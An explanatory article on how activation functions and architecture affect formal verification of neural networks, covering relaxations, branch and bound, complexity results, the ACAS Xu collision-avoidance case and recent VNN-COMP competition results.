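# How activation functions and architecture determine what can be formally verified about a neural network

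## What it means to verify a neural network

Formal verification of a neural network means proving that the network has a stated property on every input in a given set, not only on tested inputs. The approach comes from the verification of ordinary programs, which dates back to 1949, when Alan Turing published a proof that a short routine computes the factorial. *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (Albarghouthi, 2021) describes how Turing proved a small fact about each instruction, then joined these facts into a proof about the whole program. Neural network verifiers work in much the same way, one operation at a time, and how much they can prove depends heavily on which operations the network contains.

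Full correctness is usually impossible to prove because it requires an exact definition of the right answer for every input. A factorial has such a definition, but nobody can write down mathematically which arrays of pixels show a cat, and if somebody could, there would be little need for a network. Researchers therefore prove narrower properties. The most studied is robustness, which means that small changes to an input do not change the network's answer. Another is safety, such as a collision-avoidance network always turning an aircraft right when an intruder approaches from the left. *Verification of Neural Networks* (Bollig, 2026) also includes fairness (a loan decision does not change when only the applicant's gender does) and equivalence (a small network gives the same answers as the large one it replaces). A proof covers only the stated property, so a classifier can be provably robust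 around an image that it gets wrong.

### The standard problem

A neural network is a chain of layers. In the simplest kind, each layer takes a vector x, multiplies it by a matrix of weights A, adds a vector of constants b, and applies a nonlinear activation function f, giving f(Ax + b). The most common activation in verification research is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which replaces negative numbers with zero. Without activation functions, the chain would reduce to a single linear map (linear here allows an added constant). A classifier's last layer produces one score per class, and the class with the highest score is the network's answer.

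Shi, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-Bound for General Nonlinearities*, state the standard problem in one line. Combine the network and the property into a single function h, and prove that

h(x) > 0 for every x in C.

For robustness, C is the perturbation set, usually every input whose coordinates each differ by at most a small distance ε from those of a chosen input x₀. The function h is then the margin, the score of the correct class minus the highest score of any other class. If the margin is positive over all of C, the network's answer cannot change. Testing every input is infeasible even for tiny images. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values, and if each can stay the same or move one brightness step up or down, there are up to 3³⁰⁷² variants, a number with more than 1,400 digits. A network's certified accuracy is the share of test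 inputs that it classifies correctly and for which a verifier proves that the margin is positive over all of C.

A verifier can return a proof, a counterexample (an input in C that violates the property) or no answer. It is sound if it never reports a false property as proved. It is complete if, given enough time, it always finds a proof or a counterexample. Many useful verifiers are sound but incomplete. They are fast, but they sometimes return no answer for properties that are true.

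The field's annual competition, which began in 2020, scores these failures. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) defines an instance as a network, a property and a time limit. A correct proof or counterexample earns 10 points, a timeout earns nothing, and a wrong answer loses 150 points.

Soundness also depends on numerical precision. Many verification algorithms reason about exact real numbers, but computers run networks in rounded arithmetic, and the two can disagree near the boundary of a property. Earlier competitions accepted counterexamples that met the constraints only up to a small tolerance. One tool could then prove a property while another reported a counterexample to it, and the competition could score both as correct. Since 2026, a counterexample must meet the input constraints exactly, and the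 organisers recompute the output in one fixed software environment. If that output falls short of violating the property by no more than 0.0001, the tool keeps its points, but the result does not count against another tool's proof. Ladner and colleagues call the rule a compromise because the fixed environment also rounds.

### Intervals, linear relaxations and case splits

Most current verifiers work by computing a lower bound on h over the set C. If the bound is above zero, the property holds. If it is not, nothing follows yet, since the bound may simply be loose. Three tools for computing such bounds recur throughout the field, and a network with a single ReLU is enough to show how they differ:

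y + ReLU(x − y).

When x is larger than y, the ReLU outputs x − y and the network outputs x. Otherwise the ReLU outputs zero and the network outputs y. The network therefore computes max(x, y), and its largest output on the unit square, where x and y both lie between 0 and 1, is 1. Suppose we want to prove that the network's output stays below 1.6, so h is 1.6 minus that output.

Interval bound propagation computes a lower and an upper bound for every quantity in the network. The upper bound of a weighted sum uses the upper bound of each input with a positive weight and the lower bound of each input with a negative weight. Here x − y lies between −1 and 1, so ReLU(x − y) lies between 0 and 1. Adding y, which also lies between 0 and 1, gives an upper bound of 2. The bound on h is then −0.4, which is inconclusive. The bounds are loose because intervals don't track how quantities depend on each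 other. ReLU(x − y) reaches 1 only when y is 0, but the method adds that maximum to the maximum of y, which is 1.

A linear relaxation keeps some of that record. It replaces each nonlinear operation by linear constraints that contain everything the operation can do, so whatever holds under the constraints holds for the network. For a ReLU whose input v ranges from a negative number l to a positive number u, the tightest such constraints on the single unit are

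ReLU(v) ≥ 0, ReLU(v) ≥ v, and ReLU(v) ≤ u(v − l)/(u − l).

This is called the triangle relaxation because the three lines enclose a triangle on a graph. If v cannot change sign, the ReLU is linear and needs no relaxation. In the example, l is −1 and u is 1, so ReLU(x − y) is at most (x − y + 1)/2. Adding y cancels half of the y and gives (x + y + 1)/2, which is at most 1.5 on the unit square. The bound on h rises to 0.1, which proves the property. The bound of 1.5 is still 0.5 above the true maximum, because at the corner x = y = 1 the ReLU's input and output are both 0, but the triangle's upper line is at 0.5.

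Solving for the best bound under all triangle constraints is slow for large networks. Linear bound propagation, of which CROWN is the best-known version, is faster because it keeps only one lower and one upper line per unit. It works backwards from the output, replacing each unit with its lower line where the unit's coefficient is positive and its upper line where the coefficient is negative, until h has a lower bound of the form a·x + c, where x is the network's input. The minimum of this bound over the perturbation set is a·x₀ + c minus ε times the sum of the absolute values of the entries of a. The bounds l and u that each ReLU needs come from running the same procedure on the earlier layers. On the example, CROWN also gives 1.5 because it uses the same upper line.

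Suppose the property is tightened to require that the output stay below 1.2. The triangle bound for h is then −0.3, so the proof fails even though the property is true. Rewriting the network does not remove the problem. Baader, Müller and colleagues (2023) prove in *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations* that no finite ReLU network computing max(x, y) has exact triangle bounds on every box of inputs, whatever its weights and depth. A stronger relaxation helps. In *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification*, Mao, Zhang and Vechev (2024) consider the ReLU together with the value y passed alongside it. This adds the constraint ReLU(x − y) ≤ 1 − y, which gives the exact bound of 1 on the output.

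Yet the same paper proves that every fixed convex relaxation of this kind fails for some networks, and that the error can be arbitrarily large. Suppose the first half of a network can produce the points (2, 0) and (0, 2) but not their midpoint, (1, 1). Any convex set that contains the first two points must also contain (1, 1). If the second half of the network computes the distance to (1, 1) as the sum of the horizontal and vertical distances, the relaxation therefore allows a distance of 0. In the example that Mao and colleagues construct, the true minimum is 1.

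In general, an exact answer requires splitting the problem into cases, which branch and bound does systematically. For a ReLU, the natural split is at zero. In the example, when x ≤ y, the ReLU outputs 0 and the network outputs y, which is at most 1. When x ≥ y, the network outputs y + (x − y) = x, which is also at most 1. In both cases h is at least 0.2, so the property holds. The split works only with linear bounds, because when x ≥ y, plain intervals would still add the upper bound of 1 for y to the upper bound of 1 for x − y and give 2. If the property were false, for instance that the output stays below 0.9, the bound on h would stay negative after the split and lead to a counterexample such as x = 1, y = 0.

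For larger networks, the verifier repeats this step. It keeps a list of open cases, takes one, picks a neuron, splits its range and bounds the two halves. It discards any half whose lower bound is above zero and returns the rest to the list. The proof is complete when the list is empty. With k ReLUs that can change sign over the perturbation set, there may be as many as 2ᵏ cases, so the quality of the bounds determines whether the search finishes in seconds or fails to finish. The winner of the 2026 competition, α,β-CROWN, combines this kind of search with fast linear bounds computed on graphics processors. ReLU suits the search unusually well because it is linear on each side of zero, so one split there makes it exact. Splitting a smooth curve such as the sigmoid tightens the bounds, but the relaxation never becomes exact because each piece is still curved.

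### How hard the problem is in the worst case

Complexity theory sorts problems by how the time or memory they need grows with the size of the input. Verifying a network with no activation functions against linear constraints takes polynomial time, which counts as fast. With ReLUs, deciding whether a counterexample exists becomes NP-complete, as Bollig sets out. NP is the class of problems whose positive answers come with evidence that can be checked quickly. Here the evidence is the counterexample itself, which can be checked by running the network once. A problem is NP-hard if it is at least as hard as everything in NP, and NP-complete if it also belongs to NP. Nobody knows a method that is fast on all instances of an NP-complete problem, and most computer scientists expect that none exists. The complementary problem, proving that there is no counterexample, is coNP-complete, and nobody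 knows of short evidence that would always be available for it.

NEXPTIME is a harder class than NP, defined the same way except that the evidence and the time to check it may grow exponentially with the size of the problem. EXPSPACE includes all of NEXPTIME and contains every problem that a computer can solve with exponentially growing memory, however long it takes. The hardest problems in either class have been proven to have no polynomial-time algorithm, whereas for NP this is only suspected. Undecidable problems are harder still, because no algorithm solves every instance, even with unlimited time and memory.

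One kind of small network can pose verification problems at most of these levels of difficulty. *Iterated Narrow Networks* (2026) studies ReLU networks only four units wide whose output is fed back as their next input. The task is to compute the worst-case output to within any error smaller than a quarter. This is NP-hard if the limit on the number of rounds is written with one mark per round, and NEXPTIME-hard if the limit is written in binary, where 30 digits are enough for a billion rounds. With no limit, it is undecidable. Bollig shows something similar for recurrent networks, which read a sequence one symbol at a time. No algorithm can always decide whether some sequence of any length pushes such a network's score over a threshold. By contrast, verifying an ordinary ReLU network with a fixed number of inputs is always decidable.

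All of these results concern the worst case. An NP-hardness proof builds special networks that encode logic formulas, and a trained network need not resemble them. *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* (Soltanalian, 2026) shows that the hardness does not depend on weights that line up exactly, because it survives a little random noise. The construction turns a logic formula into a network with one hidden layer, and the gap between a safe and an unsafe network grows with the length of the formula. Random noise of standard deviation 2⁻¹¹ (about 0.0005) on every weight almost never closes the gap. A sound and complete verifier that was fast on average over the noise, for every starting network, would therefore give a fast randomised method for all of NP, which few researchers believe possible. But an adversary still picks the starting network, and Soltanalian does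 not claim that typical trained networks are hard to verify.

The remaining option is measurement, and a network's size is a poor predictor of the results. The benchmarks that Ladner and colleagues list include an image classifier with 138 million parameters, built from convolutions, ReLUs and max pooling. Its properties range from changes to a single pixel value to changes to all 150,528. The list also includes two image transformers, with two and three layers, which their proposers kept shallow and narrow because transformers are so difficult to verify.

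### The parts of a transformer block

A transformer, the architecture behind current language models, represents a text as a sequence of vectors, one for each token (a word or piece of a word). It passes the sequence through a stack of similar blocks, each with two main parts.

Attention moves information between positions. Each attention head has three matrices, which turn the vector at each position into a query, a key and a value. The attention score between two positions is the dot product of the query at one and the key at the other, usually divided by the square root of the number of entries in the key. Softmax exponentiates a position's scores and divides each result by their sum, which gives positive weights that add to one. The head's output at that position is the weighted average of the values. Several heads run in parallel, and another matrix combines their outputs. In models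 that generate text, each position draws only on itself and earlier positions.

The feed-forward part is an ordinary small network, typically of two layers, which acts on each position separately. Around both parts runs a residual connection, which adds a part's input to its output. Layer normalization then subtracts the mean of each vector's entries, divides by their standard deviation, and applies a learned scale and shift. In the original arrangement, which Bollig describes, a block computes

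u = Norm(x + Attention(x)), and then Norm(u + FeedForward(u)).

Many later models, GPT-2 among them, normalize before each part instead of after it.

These pieces differ greatly in how hard they are to verify. A feed-forward part with ReLUs allows the exact case splits described above. A residual connection is linear, but as in y + ReLU(x − y), the same quantity enters a sum twice, and interval bounds don't track the dependence between the two terms. In attention, the query and the key both vary with the input, so each score is a product of two varying quantities. Softmax adds exponentials and a division, and its weights then multiply values that also vary. Layer normalization divides by a number that depends on the input. The two image transformers avoid that division by using batch normalization, which at test time divides by a constant and is therefore linear.

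## ReLU networks and the aircraft collision-avoidance test

ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, and a prototype built from neural networks became a standard test case for ReLU verification. The system advises an aircraft to keep its course or turn when another aircraft, the intruder, comes near. Its developers originally stored the advice in a lookup table of more than 2 gigabytes, a lot of memory for certified aircraft hardware, then explored replacing the table with networks that need less than 3 megabytes. Earlier certification work had included 1.5 million simulated encounters, but a network accepts a continuous range of inputs, and simulations cannot rule out an error between the simulated points. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) set out to prove properties of the prototype rather than rely on simulation.

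The prototype consists of 45 networks. The previous advisory and the time left until the aircraft lose their vertical separation determine which network applies. Each network has 300 ReLUs in six hidden layers and about 13,000 parameters. It takes five numbers (the distance to the intruder, two angles and two speeds) and computes a score for each of five advisories: clear of conflict, weak left, strong left, weak right and strong right. A weak turn is 1.5 degrees per second and a strong turn is 3. The system issues the advisory with the lowest score.

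Katz and colleagues wrote down ten properties and searched for inputs that violate them. The table shows seven of the ten, with the total solving time over all the networks concerned.

| Property | Networks | Outcome | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. If the intruder is distant and much slower, the score for clear of conflict stays below a threshold | 45 | 41 proofs, 4 timeouts | 110 hours |
| 2. In similar conditions, clear of conflict never has the worst score | 36 | 1 proof, 35 counterexamples | 23 hours |
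| 3 and 4. If the intruder is directly ahead, the advisory is never clear of conflict | 42 each | 84 proofs | 11 hours |
| 5. If the intruder is near and approaching from the left, the advisory is strong right | 1 | proof | 5 hours |
| 7. If the vertical separation is large, the advisory is never a strong turn | 1 | timeout | |
| 8. If the vertical separation is large and the last advisory was weak left, the next is weak left or clear of conflict | 1 | counterexample | 11 hours |

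The other three properties concern one network each and took between 5 and 50 hours to prove. The researchers judged the 35 violations of property 2 acceptable, because the networks are strongly biased toward repeating the previous advisory, even when the intruder is far away. The counterexample to property 8 was a real disagreement with the lookup table that simulations had also shown, and the researchers planned to retrain the network. All ten properties concern a single advisory at a single moment, so none of them establishes that an aircraft following the advice will avoid a collision. Katz and colleagues left that question to future work.

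ACAS Xu is much easier for current tools. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes a benchmark of 186 instances, each with a time limit of 116 seconds. It checks properties 1 to 4 on all 45 networks and the other six on one network each. α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT and nnenum each solved all 186 instances, with 139 proofs and 47 counterexamples. That includes property 7, on which Reluplex had timed out. The tool nnenum, which runs on ordinary processors, took less than two seconds on several instances.

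### Fixing the sign of every ReLU

Both the old and the new tools rely on the fact that a ReLU is linear once the sign of its input is known. With every sign fixed, the whole network is a linear function of its input. The sign assumptions and the ACAS Xu properties are also linear inequalities, so searching for a counterexample means finding a point that satisfies a list of linear equations and inequalities. This is a linear program, which algorithms can solve in polynomial time.

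The difficulty is that 300 ReLUs have 2³⁰⁰ sign patterns, a number with 91 digits. Many of these patterns cannot occur for any input in the region, but nobody knows a fast way to tell in advance which ones.

Reluplex is designed to avoid listing every combination of active and inactive ReLUs. It extends the simplex method, a classic algorithm for linear programs that starts from a guess and repairs one violated constraint at a time. Reluplex treats each ReLU's input and output as separate variables and allows them to temporarily violate the ReLU relation. For example, the network ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) returns x when x is between 0 and 1. Suppose we want an input in that range with an output of at least 0.5. The search starts with every variable at zero, which violates only the output requirement. It raises the network's output to 0.5, then raises the first ReLU's output to 0.5 so that the sum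 is correct. That ReLU's input is still 0, so the search raises it to 0.5 as well. This forces x to be 0.5 and the second ReLU's input to be −0.5. The second ReLU's output is already 0, which is correct for a negative input, so x = 0.5 is a solution, and the search found it without splitting any ReLU into two cases.

Reluplex splits a ReLU only after repairing it five times. It also keeps recomputing the range of each variable, and a ReLU needs no split once its input range excludes zero. Katz and colleagues often found that splitting about 10% of the ReLUs made it unnecessary to split the rest. The 41 proofs of property 1 took 1.5 million splits in total, and the deepest chain of nested splits averaged 47, far below the 300 ReLUs in each network.

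General-purpose solvers did much worse than Reluplex. Katz and colleagues tested five of them on eight simpler problems involving two of the networks, with a limit of four hours per problem. The best, a commercial optimiser called Gurobi, solved three. It was fast when it could avoid splitting and timed out otherwise. Reluplex solved all eight, taking at most 93 seconds on any of them.

In robustness tests on one network, proofs took longer for larger regions of inputs. Around one of five chosen inputs, Reluplex took 6 seconds to prove that the advisory stays the same when each input value changes by at most 0.01. The proof took 221 seconds for changes of up to 0.025, 22 minutes for 0.05, and four hours for 0.1. A larger region leaves more ReLUs with an undecided sign. Proving robustness for all inputs at once, by running two copies of the network side by side on slightly different inputs,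 worked only on small networks. This method doubles the number of ReLUs and no longer limits the inputs to a small region.

These proofs could be wrong because Reluplex used rounded arithmetic for speed. It measured the accumulated error every 5,000 steps and rebuilt its equations when the error exceeded one in a million, but Katz and colleagues note that this does not guarantee soundness.

### Why ReLU verification is NP-complete

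The hardness proof in *Reluplex* converts formulas from 3-SAT, a standard NP-complete problem, into networks. A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses, each joining three terms with "or", such as "a or b or not c". The problem is to decide whether some assignment of true and false to the variables makes every clause true.

Let each variable be an input of the network, with 1 for true and 0 for false. The term "not x" becomes 1 − x. A clause with terms q₁, q₂ and q₃ becomes

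1 − ReLU(1 − q₁ − q₂ − q₃).

If all three terms are 0, the ReLU outputs 1 and the clause has the value 0. If at least one term is 1, the ReLU outputs 0 and the clause has the value 1. The ReLU makes two or three true terms count the same as one, which a linear function could not do. The network adds up the values of its n clauses, and the sum is n exactly when every clause is true. A verifier that could decide whether any input gives the output n would therefore solve 3-SAT.

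The inputs range over the whole interval from 0 to 1, however, so the construction must exclude values such as 0.5. Otherwise the formula "x or x or x, and not x or not x or not x" would seem to have a solution, because x = 0.5 gives both clauses the value 1. The gadget printed in *Reluplex* for this purpose computes ReLU(ε − x) + ReLU(x − 1 + ε) for a small ε and requires the result to lie between 0 and ε. This does not work as printed, since x = 0.5 gives 0, which is allowed. The proof is easy to repair. The expression

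x − ReLU(2x − 1)

equals x up to one half and 1 − x beyond it, so it is zero only when x is 0 or 1. Requiring it to be zero for every input excludes everything in between.

To be NP-complete, the problem must also belong to NP. Katz and colleagues offer the counterexample as evidence, but they do not show that a false property always has a counterexample whose length is polynomial in the length of the problem. Sälzer and Lange re-examined the question in *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (2021). The expanded version, *Reachability In Simple Neural Networks* (2022), directly proves the missing bound and extends membership in NP to every piecewise linear activation function. For ReLU networks, the bound holds because any counterexample has a sign pattern that takes only one bit per ReLU to write down. With that pattern fixed, the rest is a linear program, and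 a linear program with a solution always has one of polynomial length.

### Restrictions that do not make it easy

A single hidden layer is enough to make the problem hard, since every ReLU in the construction above acts directly on the inputs. A single output can also encode both requirements, by summing the clause values and subtracting x − ReLU(2x − 1) for every input x. No clause value exceeds 1 and no subtracted term is negative, so the output reaches n only if every clause is true and every input is 0 or 1. Sälzer and Lange prove that the problem is NP-hard for networks with one hidden layer and one output, and that it remains NP-hard under tight restrictions on the weights.

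These shallow networks are wide because each clause needs its own ReLU, but verification is also hard for narrow networks. Bournez, Cohen and Wurm prove in *Iterated Narrow Networks* that it is NP-complete for ordinary ReLU networks with at most four units per layer. In their proof, such a network simulates a Turing machine, an idealised computer that reads and writes symbols on an endless tape. The network stores the tape on each side of the reading head as a single number, writing each 0 as the base-4 digit 1 and each 1 as the digit 3, so the word "10" becomes 3/4 + 1/16. A stored number whose first digit is 1 is at most 1/2, and one whose first digit is 3 is at least 3/4. A ReLU network computes a continuous function, so it needs this gap to read the first symbol. In base 2 there would be no gap, since 0.0111… and 0.1000… are the same number.

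Most numbers between 0 and 1 do not encode a tape, though, and a verifier considers all of them. The network therefore uses its fourth unit as an alarm, which starts at zero, rises when the machine reads an invalid digit, and never falls. A counterexample counts only if the alarm is still at zero. The network cannot convert the invalid numbers into valid encodings instead, because any continuous function from a box into the set of valid encodings is constant.

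Feeding the output of such a four-unit network back in as its next input runs the machine for longer, which explains the three levels of difficulty described earlier. If the limit on the number of rounds is written with one mark per round, we can lay out the rounds as one network of manageable depth, and the problem stays NP-complete. If the limit is written in binary, the same layout would be exponentially deep, and the problem is NEXPTIME-complete. With no limit, the problem includes whether a Turing machine ever halts, which no algorithm can always answer. A network that controls an aircraft step by step has the same structure, because applying one map k times gives the possible states after k steps. The undecidability depends on exact real numbers, which can hold a tape of any length, whereas a computer with a fixed number of digits has only finitely many states.

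Soltanalian's result, described earlier, shows that random noise on the weights does not help in general either. A plain 3-SAT construction would not prove this, because a formula that fails by a single clause changes the output by a fixed amount, which small errors on thousands of weights could hide. Soltanalian therefore starts from the stronger theorem that it is NP-hard to distinguish satisfiable formulas from formulas where every assignment breaks at least a tenth of the clauses. The network uses four ReLUs per clause, and its largest output is (m − u)/3, where m is the number of clauses and u is the smallest number that any assignment breaks. The safe and unsafe cases then lie at least m/60, or about 0.017m, on either side of the threshold. Noise with a standard deviation of 2⁻¹¹ moves the output by at most about 0.009m on average. Both quantities grow in proportion to m, so the average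 shift stays below the margin for formulas of any size, and the probability that the noise changes the answer is at most e^(−m/8).

### The convex barrier and two ways to split

So almost every kind of ReLU network has hard cases. How often a verifier encounters them depends on its relaxation, because a loose bound leaves a case undecided, and the verifier has to split it again. Some looseness is unavoidable. Baader and colleagues proved that relaxing each ReLU separately cannot give exact bounds for max(x, y) on every box, and Mao and colleagues built networks on which even multi-neuron relaxations fail to give exact bounds.

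Multi-neuron constraints still help reduce the number of cases. In Kaulen and colleagues, α,β-CROWN's developers say that it tightens its bounds with cutting planes, which are additional linear inequalities, often over several neurons, that remove part of the relaxation without excluding anything the network can do.

A verifier can split either the inputs or the ReLUs, and y + ReLU(x − y) again shows the difference. On a square of side w where x and y have the same range, the triangle bound exceeds the true maximum by w/2, so on the unit square it gives 1.5 instead of 1. Cutting the square into quarters lowers the bound to 1.25, and cutting again lowers it to 1.125, which is enough to prove that the output stays below 1.2. In the squares away from the diagonal, x − y has a fixed sign and the bound is exact. But no number of these cuts can prove that the output never exceeds 1, because the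 bound always has some error on squares along the diagonal. A single split on the sign of the ReLU's input, x − y, is enough to prove it.

Splitting the inputs works well when there are few of them. Halving the range of each of the five ACAS Xu inputs gives 32 boxes. Doing the same to a small colour image with 3,072 values would give a 925-digit number of boxes. The tool PyRAT therefore splits inputs on smaller problems and ReLUs on larger networks.

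### ReLU networks in the annual competition

Eight teams entered VNN-COMP 2025, and one withdrew during the evaluation. The competition had 16 regular benchmarks, which needed votes from at least half of the participants, and 9 extended benchmarks, which needed only one vote. The organisers ran every tool on rented cloud machines of equal cost and limited each benchmark to six hours, so each ACAS Xu instance had only 116 seconds. They divided each tool's points on a benchmark by the best tool's points, so that a benchmark with a thousand instances counted no more than one with twelve.

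Under the strict counterexample rule, α,β-CROWN won the regular track with 1,567 of 1,600 points, followed by NeuralSAT with 1,430 and PyRAT with 1,228. The 2026 competition, whose results Ladner and colleagues presented in Lisbon, kept the standard file formats and cloud machines. Teams choose their own settings and know the benchmark families in advance. *VNN-COMP'26 Call for Participation* (Wooding, 2026) scheduled a month between the vote on benchmarks and the deadline for finished tools. The scores therefore partly reflect tuning, which Kaulen and colleagues suggest reducing in future.

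The table below gives the 2025 results of α,β-CROWN on nine benchmarks built mainly from ReLUs. An instance counts as solved if the tool found either a proof or a counterexample.

| Benchmark | Parameters | Inputs | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | 186 of 186 |
| Sentence classification (safeNLP) | 4,000 | 30 | 1,080 of 1,080 |
| Logic formulas (SAT ReLU) | 100 to 35,000 | 2 to 100 | 100 of 100 |
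| Two-level lattice networks | 17,000 to 67 million | 2 | 32 of 32 |
| Malware classification | 102,000 to 1.5 million | 4,000 | 150 of 150 |
| Image classification (CORA) | 575,000 to 1.1 million | 784 or 3,072 | 153 of 180 |
| TinyImageNet | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 175 of 200 |
| CIFAR-100 | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 129 of 200 |
| VGG-16 | 138 million | up to 150,528 | 18 of 18 |

The lattice networks have up to 67 million parameters but only two inputs, and five tools solved every instance. The CIFAR-100 networks are far smaller, but that benchmark has the lowest share of solved instances in the table. That share understates what the tool can do on such networks, because the benchmark's proposers removed every image that plain CROWN could verify. On the CORA benchmark, 131 of the 153 solved instances were counterexamples, so the result mainly reflects the ability to find errors rather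 than to prove their absence.

The logic formulas come from the same kind of construction as the NP-completeness proof and have up to 100 variables. Of the 100 formulas, 50 have a solution, and three tools solved the full set. PyRAT found all 50 solutions but proved only 9 of the other 50 formulas unsolvable. SobolBox, which samples inputs and has no sound way of proving a property, gave 33 wrong answers. A satisfying assignment can be a single corner of a 100-dimensional cube, and random points are unlikely to land near it.

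Some more established tools also made mistakes. In a benchmark of 50 instances with deliberately hidden counterexamples, CORA reported 18 proofs and NeuralSAT 12. The organisers counted all 30 proofs as wrong when they accepted counterexamples that were off by up to one in a million. The α,β-CROWN team, which had proposed the benchmark, found all 50 counterexamples. On CIFAR-100, NNV reported 190 proofs out of 200, and 19 of those proofs failed under the same tolerance. One of NNV's methods gives only probabilistic guarantees.

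The extended track included a test of what makes ReLU networks hard to verify. Its proposers took instances from ACAS Xu and three image benchmarks, rewrote some of the networks to compute the same function with more ReLUs of undecided sign, and tripled the time limit for the rewritten versions. α,β-CROWN solved 171 of the 220 instances. PyRAT solved 77, although it had missed only one of the 186 original ACAS Xu instances, and nnenum solved 24, although it had missed none of the originals. The image networks account for part of the drop, so the figures do not isolate the effect of the rewriting.

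## Sigmoid, tanh, sine and GELU networks

Many networks use activation functions that curve smoothly. The sigmoid, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), rises from 0 to 1, and the hyperbolic tangent, tanh, has the same S shape but runs from −1 to 1. GELU, which GPT-2 uses, multiplies x by the probability that a standard normal variable is below x, and looks like a ReLU with a rounded corner. Some networks that represent images or three-dimensional scenes use the sine. None of these functions consists of linear pieces, so a verifier can't fix a sign pattern and solve a linear program, as it can for a ReLU network.

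### Exact answers and Tarski's problem

A counterexample for a ReLU network with rational weights is easy to check, because the network maps rational inputs to rational outputs. A sigmoid can map a rational input to an irrational output, such as σ(1), so a computer can only approximate the scores. Wurm (2024) points out in *Robustness Verification in Neural Networks* that it might be impossible to determine which of two outputs is larger. If they are equal, computing more digits will never prove it.

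There may be no algorithm that always gives the exact answer. *DNN Verification, Reachability, and the Exponential Function Problem* (Isac, Zohar and colleagues, 2023) studies networks that may use ReLU, sigmoid, tanh and a logarithmic unit, τ(x) = ln(ReLU(x) + 1). It proves that verifying them is decidable if and only if a problem Alfred Tarski posed in the 1950s has a positive answer. Tarski had found an algorithm that decides every statement about real numbers built from addition, multiplication and comparison. The open problem is whether one also exists when the statements may contain the exponential function.

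One direction of the proof is simple. The equation y = σ(x) means the same as y(eˣ + 1) = eˣ, so a formula with exponentials can describe the whole network, and Tarski's algorithm would also verify networks. The other direction requires networks to express multiplication, although their layers only add numbers and scale them by constants. Logarithms make this possible, because ln(uv) = ln u + ln v. If u, v and w are all at least 1, the condition

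τ(w − 1) = τ(u − 1) + τ(v − 1)

holds only when w = uv. Tarski's problem also covers statements that mix "for every" with "there exists", but a known theorem turns each of them into a plain "there exists" statement, which is the form of a search for a counterexample. The equivalence is for networks that may use all four kinds of unit, so it does not show that sigmoids alone are equally hard.

Angus Macintyre and Alex Wilkie showed in 1996 that the algorithm exists if Schanuel's conjecture is true. This unproved conjecture rules out unexpected algebraic relations between numbers and their exponentials. The problem was apparently still open in November 2026, when *Iterated Narrow Networks* described decidability for smooth activations as dependent on contested hypotheses.

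For robustness, the difficulty arises only when the minimum of h over the perturbation set is exactly zero. If the minimum is positive, splitting the set finely enough eventually proves robustness. If it is negative, testing finer and finer grids of inputs eventually finds a counterexample. If it is zero, both searches can run forever.

Sine activations can be harder to verify because the sine repeats. Since sin(πx) is zero exactly when x is a whole number, formulas with sines can express equations in whole numbers, which no algorithm can always solve. Isac and colleagues note that adding both the exponential and the sine to Tarski's setting makes it undecidable. *Complexity of Neural Network Training and ETR* (2023) reports that training is also undecidable if the network may use sine activations. In both cases, though, the variables have an unlimited range, whereas a sine has only finitely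 many zeros over a bounded perturbation set.

In Wurm's results, the easiest networks to verify are the two kinds described earlier, those with no activation functions (polynomial time) and those with piecewise linear ones (coNP). For robustness, both results require a perturbation set that limits the largest change to any coordinate or the sum of the changes, not the Euclidean distance. *The Existential Theory of the Reals as a Complexity Class* (2024) summarizes Wurm's earlier work as showing that the search for a counterexample is ∃ℝ-hard for many common nonlinear activations. The search is then at least as hard as deciding whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a real solution, a decidable problem that most researchers believe is harder than anything in NP. For example, units that square their input let a network multiply, because xy = ((x + y)² − x² − y²)/2, and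 a network with sums and products can compute any polynomial. Wurm warns that for activations similar to the exponential function, verification may be as hard as Tarski's problem.

### Allowing a tolerance

A small tolerance, δ, removes the problem of ties. In δ-robust verification, the verifier looks for an input whose output lands in a forbidden region. It must answer "yes" if some output comes within δ of the region, and "no" if every output stays more than 2δ away. If the closest output is between δ and 2δ away, either answer is acceptable. A "no" still proves that no output lands in the region, since any such output would require a "yes", but a "yes" may mean only that some output comes within 2δ of it.

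The problem is then NP-complete, as it is for ReLU networks. Isac and colleagues cite this result for sigmoids and other activations with a limited slope. *Iterated Narrow Networks* proves it even for networks six units wide. The theorem covers tanh, sigmoid, GELU, sine and most other smooth activations in use, but not softmax or attention.

The evidence for a "yes" is again an input with a short description. A checker computes the network's output to within δ/4 and accepts the input if the result is at most 1.5δ from the forbidden region. If the true output is within δ of the region, the computed output is at most 1.25δ away and the checker accepts; if the true output is more than 2δ away, the computed output is more than 1.75δ away and the checker rejects.

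To show that the problem is also NP-hard, Bournez, Cohen and Wurm convert their four-unit-wide ReLU networks into smooth ones. A very short stretch of a smooth curve is almost straight, so a unit that uses only that stretch can pass a number along nearly unchanged. Four such units carry the network's four values, while two more approximate one ReLU at a time. The total error stays within a quarter of the original tolerance, which is too little to turn a "yes" into a "no". So with a tolerance, the problem is in this sense equally hard for smooth and ReLU networks.

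### What a split achieves

In practice, ReLUs and smooth activations differ mainly in how much a verifier gains from a split. On an interval of width w, a smooth curve differs from its secant, the straight line joining its two ends, by at most w²/8 times the largest magnitude of its second derivative, which measures how sharply the curve bends.

| Function | Largest second derivative | Error limit at width 2 | Error limit at width 1 |
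|---|---|---|---|
| Sigmoid | 0.096 | 0.048 | 0.012 |
| Tanh | 0.770 | 0.385 | 0.096 |
| GELU | 0.798 | 0.399 | 0.100 |
| Sine | 1 | 0.500 | 0.125 |

The sigmoid's errors are small partly because it is a scaled-down version of tanh, with tanh(x) = 2σ(2x) − 1. The actual errors can be smaller than these limits. For the sigmoid between 0 and 2, the largest error is 0.041. Splitting the interval at 1 reduces it to 0.007 on the left and 0.012 on the right.

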